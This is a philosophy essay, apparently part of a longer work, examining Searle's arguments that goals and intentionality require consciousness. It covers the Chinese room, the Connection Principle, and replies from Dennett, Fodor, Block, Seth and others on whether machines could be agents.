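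Searle treats most talk about the minds of machines like the remark that a lawn is thirsty. Saying that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, or that a carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture, does no harm as long as nobody takes it literally. On this view, the sentences in a Smallville agent's file would have derived intentionality, because their meaning comes from people who speak English.

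Searle distinguishes having goals from behaving as if one had them mainly because, without the distinction, everything would have a mind, which is absurd. Water flowing downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom, and we could describe it as seeking the line of least resistance and calculating the angle of the slope. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. Everything obeys laws of nature, so everything behaves regularly enough for someone to describe it as following a rule or acting on a desire.

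This shows that we need a distinction between having goals and seeming to have them, but the functional account already provides one. Water that collects in a hollow stays there, even if a lower valley lies over a small ridge. A hiker who wanted to reach the valley would climb the ridge. The water fails Pettit's tests because it doesn't adjust its behaviour to reach the bottom, so a functionalist can agree with Searle that it only seems to seek the bottom.

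Searle's harder example is the digestive tract. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls it a "highly intelligent organ" and mentions that people often call the gut wall the "gut brain". The tract senses the quantity, thickness and chemical composition of food, and adjusts its contractions to suit. Searle asks whether anyone really thinks there is no difference in principle between the gut brain and the brain. The gut is a better candidate for agency than water, because it registers differences that matter to digestion and responds to them. But what it registers about a meal guides little besides moving and mixing that meal. A functionalist can for this reason deny that the gut is an agent, or can allow that it has a little of what agents have.

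None of the things in these examples behaves fully like an agent. Searle disagrees with the functional account about systems that do, so examples like water and stones can't settle that dispute.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett denies that any further fact separates real believers from things that merely behave like them. In his view, a believer is anything whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this treatment the intentional stance and contrasts it with two others. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we rely on what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. An ordinary player facing a good chess computer would find neither of these much use, and does better to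 assume that the machine wants to win and knows the rules.

This can make belief seem to depend on who is watching. Dennett replies with a story about Martians who can use physics to predict human movements particle by particle. An earthling hears a woman tell her husband on the phone that he may bring his boss home for dinner if he picks up some wine. The earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, so the earthling's success looks like magic to him. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

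The story is a good answer to the charge that beliefs depend on the observer. It doesn't help with Blockhead, since Blockhead's behaviour would show the same pattern. So Dennett's view needs the kind of condition on inner organisation that Blockhead fails.

Dennett also argues that human intentionality is derived. Suppose a vending machine built to detect American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In New York, accepting that coin is a mistake. If its owners move the machine to Panama to collect those coins, the same inner state counts as correct. What the state means depends on what the machine is for. Fodor agreed with Searle that this is true of vending machines but not of people. Dennett thinks it is true of people too, with natural selection in place of the engineers.

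Searle can't accept this, because he thinks that nothing in nature has a function apart from the interests of conscious beings. The heart causes blood to circulate, and we call that its function because we value it. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, points out that on this view an aeroplane's wings are really for flying, because engineers meant them to be, but an eagle's are not. This is a serious objection, because a biologist who thinks that eagles' wings are adaptations for flight seems closer to the truth than one who thinks that they are for displaying feathers. But natural selection has no purposes, so Dennett still has to explain how it could give rise to creatures that do.

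In the same review, Dennett uses a spider to argue against a sharp line. Suppose scientists find one state in a spider's nervous system that tracks where the fly is in the web, and two others that correspond to the best and second-best routes to it. Searle holds that a creature is either conscious or not, although conscious creatures can be more or less so. On his view, these states may really be about the fly and the routes if the spider is conscious, but otherwise they are not about anything and the scientists have been speaking in metaphors. Searle says he doesn't know whether fleas, crabs or snails are conscious.

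Searle could fairly reply that there may be a line even if nobody knows which side spiders are on. But if something blocks the best route and the spider takes the other, the three states explain its choice equally well whether or not the spider feels anything. Searle still needs a reason to think that this explanation would be literally true if the spider feels something and only a metaphor if it doesn't.

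### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a system could behave exactly like someone who understands a language without understanding anything. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could give answers like this too.

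Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the symbols he returns are answers. In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer following the same rules would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

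He later stated the argument more formally:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They are defined by operations on symbols, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, such as the belief that it is raining or the desire for a glass of water.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough to give the symbols any content.
4. Therefore, running a program is never enough by itself for having a mind.

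The argument is valid, so the question is whether premise 3 is true. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, calls it a simple logical truth. One reason to believe it is that the same formal system can have many interpretations. Rules that produce sensible answers about hamburgers might produce moves in some game if we read the symbols differently. The room is supposed to illustrate the premise, because the man has all the rules but doesn't know what the symbols mean.

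Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Block's conversation machine looks up its answers in a table, so requiring a better kind of processing would exclude it. Searle argues that no program would be enough, even one that processed information exactly as people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he aims to refute functionalism in general, and the argument counts especially against theories that treat minds as information-processing systems.

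### Who or what fails to understand?

The systems reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols. Even if he doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system might. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so nothing in him could understand it either.

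That inference is hasty, because something inside a person can be in a state that the person isn't in. A pregnant woman, for example, can be awake while the child inside her is asleep. McCarthy, in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), says that Searle confuses his own mental qualities with those of another process that he is carrying out. If someone asked the man in the room in Chinese whether he understood Chinese, the rules might lead him to write "Of course". If someone asked him in English, he would say no. The two answers could come from different processes in the same head.

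Searle's better response is to ask why anyone should believe that the second process understands. The only evidence is that it gives the right answers by running a program, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. He adds that by this standard the stomach might understand something, since we can describe it as processing information. So neither the Chinese room nor the systems reply settles whether the system understands. Functionalists have no strong reason to give up their view, but Searle has shown how surprising its consequences can be.

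The robot reply matters more for agency. Suppose the computer controls a robot, with a camera for seeing and limbs for moving about and hammering nails. Its symbols then have causes and effects in the world, so perhaps they mean something. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. The robot's arm moves without his intending it, and he thinks the robot has no intentions either.

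Suppose the man in Searle's argument is inside Pettit's bottle robot. When a bottle falls, the camera sends him a row of squiggles. He finds the matching rule and passes out another row, which makes the arm lever the bottle upright. He doesn't want the bottle upright, because he doesn't know there is a bottle. According to Searle's argument, nothing else in the robot wants it upright either.

In a short comment published alongside Searle's paper, Fodor agreed that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs and desires. But he thought a robot might have them if its symbols also had the right causal connections with the world. In his view, Searle had shown only that an odd kind of connection that runs through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind. Searle replied that a causal connection would make no difference. Even if the symbol for egg foo yung were causally connected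 with egg foo yung, the man would have no way of knowing this, and the symbol would still mean nothing to him.

Fodor has the stronger argument here. On his theory, a creature thinks in its inner symbols without interpreting them, and the mechanism that moves them around doesn't know what they mean. The man is doing the mechanism's job, so we should expect him not to know either. Since the question is whether the robot is an agent, his ignorance doesn't matter. But Fodor's proposal is incomplete, because he has to say which connections are the right ones. A horse on a dark night might cause someone to think "cow", but that doesn't make her symbol for cows also mean horses.

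### Searle and Fodor as rivals

If Searle's argument works, classical symbol processing is not enough for having goals. A robot with Searle inside could carry out the same formal steps as the creature outside the shed and get the key, but on Searle's view the robot would never have wanted it.

This doesn't refute the architectural requirement, which concerns what an agent must have, not what is enough to make one. Someone could consistently hold that an agent needs both classical symbols and conscious experience. But Searle sees no reason to think that formal symbol processing contributes anything to his understanding of English, let alone that understanding requires it. He and Fodor therefore offer competing explanations of how a physical thing can have goals. Fodor appeals to structured symbols, their roles and their causal connections with the world, while Searle appeals to whatever about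 brains produces minds.

The Chinese room argument also doesn't establish what the room lacks, which might be experience, Fodor's causal connections, or a history of learning what the symbols stand for. So it doesn't demonstrate that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states. Searle wrote in 1979, a year before he published the argument, that he believed this but didn't know how to demonstrate it.

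### Intention and the experience of acting

Searle's theory of action is another place to look for a link between agency and experience. In *Intentionality* (1983), he distinguishes two kinds of intention. If you decide at breakfast to phone your sister tonight, you have a prior intention. When you pick up the phone and dial, you have an intention in action. Many actions involve only an intention in action, as when someone who is thinking hard gets up and paces around the room without having planned to.

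Searle holds that an intention represents its own role in bringing about what the person intends. Suppose you intend to raise your arm, but before you do, a friend pulls it up with a string. Your arm has gone up, but you haven't carried out your intention, because the intention didn't cause the movement. In a planned action, the prior intention causes the intention in action, which causes the movement. Raising your arm consists of the intention in action and the movement it causes. This explains why Davidson's unnerved climber didn't let go of the rope intentionally. A wish loosened his grip, but he had no intention in action of letting go.

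So far, nothing in the theory excludes the bottle robot, because its control system might contain a state that represents the arm as lifting the bottle because of that very state. Searle brings in experience with two medical cases. William James described a patient who had lost all feeling in one arm. A doctor held the arm down and told the patient, whose eyes were closed, to raise it. When the patient opened his eyes, he was surprised that it hadn't moved. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made conscious patients' hands move by stimulating their brains with an electrode, and the patients said that Penfield had done it, not them. Searle concludes that James's patient had an experience of acting even though his arm didn't move, and that Penfield's patients lacked that experience when their hands moved.

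Searle says that people sometimes act intentionally without any conscious experience of acting, and that the intention in action then exists without the experience. For example, a driver absorbed in conversation may change gear on purpose without any experience of doing so. When there is an experience of acting, it has the same content as the intention in action, but it may also have a felt quality that the intention doesn't need.

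This weakens the view that people usually attribute to Searle. His theory of action doesn't require experience for every action, so the movements of Penfield's patients failed to be actions because they lacked an intention, and the patients' lack of experience was only evidence of that. To derive a phenomenal requirement from Searle, one has to say that the driver's intention counts as an intention because the driver is capable of experience. Searle came to hold something like this in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), which defends what he called the Connection Principle, according to which every unconscious belief, desire or intention must in principle be able to become conscious. But that principle needs its own argument, which the theory of action doesn't supply.

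Searle also thinks that actions depend on many abilities and habits that are neither conscious nor represented, which he calls the Background. A beginner on skis may tell herself to keep her weight on the downhill ski. An expert no longer follows that instruction, even unconsciously, because her body has learned what to do. Similarly, someone who walks across a room needs no belief that the floor is solid, because she is simply ready to walk on it. Searle therefore doesn't have to choose, as Fodor did, between an unconscious symbol and a belief that has no effect.

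### The self in *Rationality in Action*

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle links agency to consciousness much more directly. He argues that when we choose, our reasons usually don't seem to force the choice on us. Someone with good reasons to vote for either of two candidates still has to make up her mind, and then she has to go and vote. If she has decided to learn German, she has to keep making the effort for years. Searle calls this apparent lack of sufficient causes "the gap".

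He then asks what explains her choice if her reasons didn't settle it. He answers that she acted on one of the reasons and made it effective. To make sense of this, he says, we have to suppose a conscious self that persists through time, weighs reasons, and can decide and act on them. A bundle of beliefs and desires that caused movements would not be enough. Searle doesn't limit such choices to people, since he begins the book by crediting chimpanzees with rational decisions.

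Searle concludes in this book that rational agents are conscious selves. But his argument, like Fodor's from considered action, starts from deliberate choice, and much of what agents do isn't deliberate. A cat that retreats from a dog may experience no gap between its fear and its retreat. The driver who changes gear without noticing doesn't experience a gap either, yet on Searle's own theory he acts intentionally.

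The argument also relies on how choosing seems to the person who chooses. Searle admits that the gap might be an illusion and that the brain's earlier states might settle every decision. If so, it is unclear why a creature would have to feel free in order to act on its reasons. At most, Searle has shown what we must assume about ourselves when we deliberate.

### Biological naturalism

Searle holds a view of the mind called biological naturalism, on which brain processes cause consciousness, and consciousness is a biological phenomenon like digestion or photosynthesis. He concludes that, because brains cause minds, anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's. A program alone lacks these powers, since it is only a formal description that many different machines could fit.

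Searle allows that something without neurons could meet this requirement. Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of something else, and he compares this to the question of whether a plant could photosynthesise without chlorophyll. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) adds that, for all we know, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

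However, the other system can't need all of the brain's causal powers, such as the power to move a kitchen scale. It needs only those that are enough to produce a mind. The requirement then amounts to saying that whatever produces a mind must be able to produce one, which Searle calls trivial. It doesn't help us decide whether a particular machine can produce a mind. A functionalist can accept it and say that the relevant powers come from how the brain's parts affect one another.

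Searle tries to rule out that answer with another example. A man turns valves on and off in a huge system of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything.

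The comparison with rain is less convincing for agency than for experience. A computer that simulates a storm doesn't produce rain, but a computer that controls the bottle robot actually sets the bottle upright. Searle would answer that the robot moved the bottle without wanting to. That may be right, but the comparison with rain supports it only if wanting is more like wetness, which a computer can only simulate, than like steering, which a computer can actually do.

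Another thought experiment from the 1992 book separates behaviour from experience more carefully. Doctors replace your failing brain with silicon chips, piece by piece. Searle describes three possible results. Your mental life might continue as before. It might continue while you gradually lose the power to move, so that the doctors give you up for dead. Or your experience might shrink to nothing while your body behaves as usual. In that case, you would hear your own voice say "I see a red object in front of me", although you could see nothing and had no control over what it said.

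Dennett replies that Searle has overlooked a possibility. Even if you are fading away, the chips might have produced another conscious being, who now uses your body and your memories and answers to your name. If so, someone does see the red object. Searle gives us no way to find out, since you can't report what is happening to you and the doctors see the same behaviour either way. The story may still show that behaviour could continue without experience, but it doesn't show that a body without experience would have no goals if it still kept your appointments and defended your opinions.

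### Does consciousness depend on life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a different version of biological naturalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle's version doesn't require life, so on his view a silicon machine with the right causal powers would be conscious even if it didn't grow, feed or repair itself.

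Seth first questions whether computation is enough for consciousness. In computation as Turing described it, only the order of the steps matters, not how long each takes. But the brain also depends on precise timing, continuous electrical fields and chemicals that spread through its tissue. Some biological processes, such as metabolism, need particular materials. If consciousness depends on features like these, a computer could run a perfect program and have no experience.

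Seth's positive case starts with the fact that a brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of its body, including its heartbeat and blood chemistry. He thinks that feelings and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation. Regulation also happens within living cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things. He doesn't assume that life has to be based on carbon.

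This makes the requirement more specific than Searle's appeal to causal powers, since biologists can study metabolism and self-repair. How much depends on life itself is still uncertain. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a non-living machine could have those properties, they would be a reason to look for consciousness in it.

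Seth's argument is about consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence. He adopts a definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which closely resembles the functional account of agency. He says a system could in principle behave intelligently without conscious experience, although in practice the two may depend on each other. To feel regret, for instance, a creature plausibly has to be able to reason about the consequences of its actions and choose between plans. Someone could therefore accept everything Seth says about consciousness and still count the bottle robot as an agent.

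Searle claims that goals require consciousness, and Seth claims that consciousness requires life. Together these claims imply that every agent must be alive, but neither is enough alone. If only Searle's claim were true, a conscious silicon Martian could be an agent without being alive. A machine without life or experience could still have goals if only Seth's claim were true.

Some philosophers connect goals directly with life. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has to feed to survive, so it may seem to have something at stake that the bottle robot doesn't. Anyone who denies that the robot is an agent for this reason is imposing a biological requirement, not a phenomenal one. The bacterium would meet the biological requirement even if it had no experience, and a conscious machine that didn't need to keep itself going would fail it.

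## Searle's argument that every belief and desire must be able to become conscious

People are unaware of nearly everything they believe and want at any moment. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado and still wants his daughter to do well. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on experience has to explain how he can have goals while experiencing nothing. Searle's explanation is the Connection Principle, which he defends in his 1990 article and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. According to this principle, an unconscious belief or desire is a mental state only because it could become conscious. If Searle is right, a robot that can never be conscious of anything has no beliefs or desires, however well it performs its task.

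### From a sleeper's thirst to the principle

Searle compares his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with the layer of myelin around his nerve fibres. He is usually not conscious of either, and his mental life depends on both, so he asks why only the belief is mental.

His answer relies on what he calls aspectual shape, the particular way a thought presents its object. Suppose a man goes to bed wanting a glass of water. Water is H₂O, but he knows no chemistry, so he doesn't want a glass of H₂O. He falls into a dreamless sleep, still wanting the water. The book's argument has seven steps, which apply to him roughly as follows.

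1. Really wanting something differs from only behaving as if one wanted it.
2. The sleeping man really wants water. His desire can explain what he does later only if we mean this literally.
3. Every belief or desire has an aspectual shape. The man wants the stuff as water and not as H₂O, and this difference matters from his point of view.
4. No description of his behaviour or his neurons fully captures this shape.
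5. While he is in a dreamless sleep, his desire consists of nothing but facts about his neurons.
6. His desire therefore seems to have a shape and also to consist entirely of things that have none. Searle sees only one way out, which is that an unconscious desire is a state that could be conscious. A conscious desire for water has its shape in the man's experience of wanting it.
7. What exists during the night is a brain state that can cause a conscious desire for water. Repression or brain damage may stop it from doing so, but it still has the power, just as a bottle of poison is poison even if nobody drinks it.

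Step 4 is the least obvious. Searle points out that whatever the man does to get water is also a way of getting H₂O. We could wake him and ask whether he wants water, then whether he wants H₂O. He might say yes to the first and no to the second, but his answers would show which he wants only if he means by these words what we mean by them. Searle also imagines a "brain-o-scope" that shows which desires go with which patterns of neurons. Anyone using it would still have to infer the desire from the neurons, using some law that connects the two.

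Searle rejects the common picture of unconscious thoughts as fish that keep their shape when they swim too deep for us to see. He thinks that only conscious thoughts have such a shape in the full sense, and that an unconscious thought has one only through what it could cause.

### What the principle excludes

Searle calls an unconscious state shallow if it can in principle become conscious, and deep if it can't. The sleeper's desire and a repressed hatred are both shallow. Searle concludes that deep unconscious beliefs and desires don't exist.

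Much of cognitive science seems to need mental states that could never become conscious. Some linguists hold that speakers follow grammatical rules they could never become aware of, and some psychologists hold that seeing involves inferences that are unconscious in the same way. According to González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, Fodor thought that discovering deeply unconscious mental states was what made cognitive science fun. Searle thinks these scientists have discovered something about brains but misdescribed it. When you turn your head while looking at a tree, a reflex moves your eyes the other way and keeps the image steady. We can explain this reflex by the wiring that produces it and by its usefulness, without supposing that the brain follows a rule about keeping images steady. Searle wants to explain grammar and vision in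 the same way.

Searle's argument conflicts with part of Fodor's account of action. The man's desire for water and his belief that there is a tap in the kitchen can both become conscious, so Searle accepts them. But Fodor thinks that getting from these two states to a walk to the kitchen takes operations on inner symbols, and nobody can become aware of those operations. Block (1990) points out in *Consciousness and accessibility* that cognitive scientists don't much care whether such processes count as mental, so long as they represent something. But Searle thinks that a state without an aspectual shape isn't about anything, so if he is right, Fodor's symbols would be patterns in the brain with no meaning.

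### From mental states to agents

So far, the principle concerns single states. The phenomenal requirement concerns whole agents, and getting from one to the other takes a further argument:

1. An agent acts on its goals and its representations of its surroundings.
2. Goals and representations are intentional states with aspectual shapes.
3. Every such state is conscious or could become conscious.
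4. A state can become conscious only in a being that is capable of conscious experience.
5. Therefore every agent is capable of conscious experience.

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, notes that Searle claims both that every belief and desire must be able to become conscious (the Connection Principle) and that only conscious beings have beliefs and desires, and that the first claim implies the second. The second doesn't imply the first, because it might be true that only conscious beings have beliefs even if some of their beliefs could never become conscious. An objection to the Connection Principle can therefore undermine Searle's argument for the second claim without showing that the claim is false.

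Premise 2 is open to doubt as well. Kriegel describes a fish that detects an approaching whale and flees because a state of its brain carries information about the whale. But there may be no fact about whether the information is that a whale is coming or that a collection of joined-up whale parts is. If aspectual shape requires such fine distinctions, the fish's state may not have one, although it still guides the fish to safety. Searle would say that unless the fish can be conscious, it only behaves as if it perceived a whale. A functionalist can answer that "representation" in the definition of an agent never required distinctions as fine as the one between wanting water and wanting H₂O. The phenomenal requirement would then fail at premise 2, even if Searle were right about aspectual shape.

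### Could neurons give a desire its shape?

Step 4 of Searle's argument looks weaker when we consider everything the man would do. In a laboratory, he might walk past a bottle labelled "H₂O" and drink from one labelled "water", while a thirsty chemist would drink from either. Searle would reply that this depends on how the man understands the labels. He would be right, so no single piece of behaviour can settle what the man wants. But Searle needs the stronger claim that nothing about the man except his consciousness could settle it.

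Block mentions a language of thought as one alternative. On a theory like Fodor's, the man might have a simple inner symbol for water, while the chemist also has a compound symbol with parts that stand for hydrogen and oxygen. Both symbols refer to the same substance, but only the compound one leads to thoughts about hydrogen. Wanting water and wanting H₂O would then differ because they involve different symbols, whether or not the person was awake. Fodor would still have to explain why a symbol refers to water, but Searle's example doesn't show that the explanation must involve consciousness.

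Searle might repeat that a description of neurons, or of symbols in neurons, isn't a description of a desire. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, replies that this could mean two things. One is that facts about neurons don't logically imply that the man wants water rather than H₂O. But the neurons might still cause him to want water rather than H₂O. Searle thinks that neurons cause conscious desires, although no description of the neurons logically implies those desires either.

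Searle could instead mean that the sleeper's neurons cannot produce a state with an aspectual shape. If his reason is that no neurons can, then conscious desires lack an aspectual shape too, which contradicts his view that brain processes are enough to cause every mental fact. If his reason is that only the neurons behind conscious states can, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Ludwig's objection is more persuasive because he accepts the Connection Principle and thinks it needs a different argument.

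According to Ludwig, Searle described his argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative". On this reading, the principle is put forward as the best account of how an unconscious desire can have a shape, so it has to compete with other accounts. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) defends one based on Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which says roughly that a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they kept being reproduced. A state might be about water because its function is to get the animal to water. This account can distinguish water from sand, but it has more trouble distinguishing water from H₂O, because every ancestor that drank one drank the other. Searle is therefore right that functions alone may be too coarse. But functions could determine which substance a state is about, and differences between symbols could determine how the state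 presents it.

The requirement that an aspect matter to the agent may make Searle's conclusion look more obvious than it is. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces his argument to the assumption that whatever belongs to a subject's point of view must be conscious. An unconscious desire can meet the requirement if an aspect can matter to someone by affecting what he infers and does. But if an aspect must be felt to matter, then step 3, which covers every belief and desire, already contains much of the conclusion. Barz (2007), in *Is there a conceptual connection between intentionality and consciousness?*, also finds Searle's terms ambiguous, and argues that however they are read, at least one premise is false.

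### What the sleeper has while he sleeps

Searle's account of unconscious desires may not support his claim in step 2 that the sleeping man literally wants water, because he says in step 5 that nothing exists during the night except neurons at work. González-Castán suspects that Searle has changed how he uses the word "unconscious". A blue T-shirt is still a T-shirt, whereas a false diamond isn't a diamond. Searle treats an unconscious desire as a kind of desire, like a blue T-shirt, but by step 7 it looks more like a false diamond, a brain state that isn't a desire yet but could produce one.

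Searle replies to critics, in a passage González-Castán quotes, that talk of unconscious mental states is "talk of the causal powers of the system". That makes the principle coherent, since poison on a shelf is still poison when it isn't poisoning anyone. But it is less clear that a power to cause conscious thoughts can explain what someone does while not having those thoughts.

Searle discusses a man who is told under hypnosis to crawl around on the floor after he wakes. Once awake, the man says that he may have lost his watch and starts crawling. Searle agrees that he is unconsciously obeying the hypnotist and that the watch isn't his real reason. Prata (2022), in *O problema da forma aspectual na concepção de Searle sobre o inconsciente*, argues that an unconscious state that causes behaviour in this way must already have its aspectual shape.

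The same argument applies to water. Suppose a woman absorbed in a phone call fills a glass at the tap and drinks it without thinking about water. If her desire for water explains why she went to the tap and not to the bottle marked "H₂O", then the way her desire presented the water affected what she did while the desire was unconscious. Searle could reply that only her neurons affected what she did, and that we identify their state by the conscious desire it could have caused. But then that conscious desire, which never occurred, only gives us a name for the cause and doesn't help explain her action. Searle took unconscious desires literally because they explain behavior, so Prata's objection seems hard to answer.

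Schröder (1995), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, raises the related problem that a state doesn't keep its aspectual shape merely because it could become conscious. If a desire gets its shape from actually being experienced, then a desire that could be experienced but isn't has only a possible shape.

### People who can never notice that they want water

Searle considers a possible counterexample. Suppose that people want water if and only if their brains are in a certain configuration. Some people have the configuration and look for water as everyone else does, but they can never become conscious of wanting it because of how their brains work, not because of illness or injury. They seem to have a desire that can't become conscious even in principle.

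Searle replies that something about these people's brains must be blocking the desire from becoming conscious. He argues that we identified the configuration as a desire for water because it causes conscious desires for water in other people, and that it has the same power in these people even though its usual effect is blocked. Their desire could therefore still become conscious in principle, as his argument requires.

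Block turns this reply against Searle with an example from pronunciation. In many English accents, "finger" has a hard "g" that "singer" lacks. Roughly, speakers leave out the hard "g" when the word comes from a verb ending in "ng", as "singer" comes from "sing". They do this with new words too. If you tell them that to "bling" is to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", without the hard "g". Perhaps their brains represent the rule although they aren't aware of using one, which would be the kind of deep unconscious state that Searle rejects.

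Block imagines people who are more conscious than we are. They are aware of applying the rule, and their brains are in a certain state whenever they apply it. If our brains are in the same state when we say "singer", then by Searle's reasoning our use of the rule is also accessible to consciousness in principle, and something about our brains is blocking that access. Block concludes that a similar story would make any deep unconscious state acceptable by Searle's standard.

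Searle could avoid this by saying that a state counts as accessible only if it could become conscious in the brain that has it, given how that brain works. But that would imply that the people in his own example don't want water, even though they drink it when they find it and have the same brain state as everyone else who wants it. González-Castán points out that a substance can be poisonous to one kind of animal and harmless to another, so we have to specify which animals it can poison. Similarly, a brain state might cause conscious thoughts in one kind of brain and not in another, and Searle doesn't settle which brains count.

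His reply also weakens the phenomenal requirement. If a being had all of our brain states, but something blocked every one of them from becoming conscious, its beliefs and desires would still be real by Searle's reasoning about the thirsty people. The being could then be an agent even though its brain never allowed it to feel anything. If Searle says that it is still capable of consciousness "in principle", his requirement excludes only beings with the wrong sort of brain state, not beings without experience.

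Block also complains that "conscious" is ambiguous. In one sense, a state is conscious if the person can use it in reasoning and report it. The principle is implausible in that sense, because two states could be exactly alike in themselves even though only one was available to the parts of the mind that reason and speak. The other might still influence what the person did. It would be odd to say that only the first was mental, or that only the first had an aspectual shape.

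"Conscious" can also refer to experience, and Block asks how Searle knows that deep unconscious states aren't conscious in this sense. In one experiment, people heard a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the ignored programme beyond details such as whether the speaker was a man or a woman, yet its content affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. Perhaps some part of the mind experienced that content but couldn't pass the experience on to the parts that make reports.

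In his reply, Searle says that he means only the second sense, the awareness that begins when we wake and continues until we fall into a dreamless sleep. This includes things at the edge of attention, such as the feel of a shirt on one's neck. Block suggests that a driver on "automatic pilot" may not be conscious in the first sense. Searle answers that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash. He is probably right about human drivers, but applying the argument to agents in general would assume that nothing can steer safely without experience.

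### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle hasn't stated any version of his principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science.

Searle's claim would be harmless if it meant only that we can imagine any unconscious state being conscious. Fodor and Lepore describe a pill that makes people aware of how they process language. Anyone who took it could discover the rules of English by looking inward, but this wouldn't prove linguists' theories wrong. Linguists claim that speakers use certain rules unconsciously, not that speakers could never become conscious of them.

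It would also be harmless to say that for every unconscious thought, someone could have a conscious thought with the same content. Linguists, for example, consciously think about the rules they believe speakers follow unconsciously. The principle conflicts with cognitive science only if it says that the laws of nature would have allowed each particular unconscious state, and not just another state like it, to be conscious. Fodor and Lepore argue against this version as follows.

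1. A particular mental state couldn't have been a state of a different kind. The sleeper's desire for water, for instance, couldn't have been a doubt about whether there is any water.
2. What kind of state something is depends at least partly on what it can cause.
3. Whether a state is conscious affects what it can cause.
4. So for all we know, making an unconscious state conscious would sometimes change what kind of state it is. The result would be a new state, not the old one made conscious.
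5. If this is true of even one unconscious intentional state, then that state couldn't have been conscious, and this version of the principle is false.

Searle cannot consistently reject premise 3, because he insists that consciousness affects what people do. Premise 2 is also compatible with his views, since it concerns only what makes a state a desire rather than a doubt, not what makes it a desire for water.

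Fodor and Lepore illustrate the argument with tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people can't produce a word but guess its first letter and number of syllables much better than chance. On one explanation, each word a person knows has an inner representation with a level of activity, and the person becomes conscious of the word when that level passes a threshold. Just below the threshold, the representation leads to good guesses and frustration, while above it the person simply says the word. These effects are so different that a particular tip-of-the-tongue event perhaps couldn't have been an event of remembering the word, just as a whisper perhaps couldn't have been a shout of the same words.

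Fodor and Lepore admit that their objection is technical and that they don't know whether the example is right. The example only has to be possible, because Searle has given no reason to exclude it. But Searle can reply with step 7 of his argument, which says that unconscious states can *cause* conscious thoughts. A cause doesn't have to be the same state as its effect. The sleeper's brain state could cause a new, conscious desire for water when he wakes, and it wouldn't matter that the original desire never became conscious.

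This version needs a rule for which causes count. As González-Castán points out, a seed can cause a tree without being an unconscious tree. Similarly, too little water in the blood can cause a conscious desire for water without being an unconscious one. A natural way to distinguish them is that an unconscious desire combines with beliefs to guide what someone does, whereas a shortage of water in the blood doesn't combine with beliefs. But that is a functionalist answer, and it gives consciousness little role in determining what counts as a desire.

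One of the versions of Searle's claim that Fodor and Lepore call harmless is that there can't be an intentional zombie, a creature that has intentional states but can't have conscious ones. They grant that this is plausible at first sight, and they call it harmless because cognitive scientists attribute unconscious states to people and other creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But this version matters a great deal for agency, because it is enough to support the phenomenal requirement, which excludes only agents that can never be conscious. Fodor and Lepore's objection to the stronger version therefore doesn't refute the requirement. They add, however, that Searle hasn't explained why zombies are impossible or shown that consciousness is what separates real intentionality from imitations.

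### Zombies and rabbits

Block had objected to Searle that intentional zombies seem possible, which would make the Connection Principle false. Searle's answer is his most direct argument that a being without consciousness can't want anything. Suppose we build a zombie that looks for water. Searle asks what could make it true that the zombie wants the stuff as water and not as H₂O. We could program it to say "I want water, but I don't want any H₂O", but that would show what it wants only if it meant by these words what we mean by them, and Searle thinks nothing could make that true.

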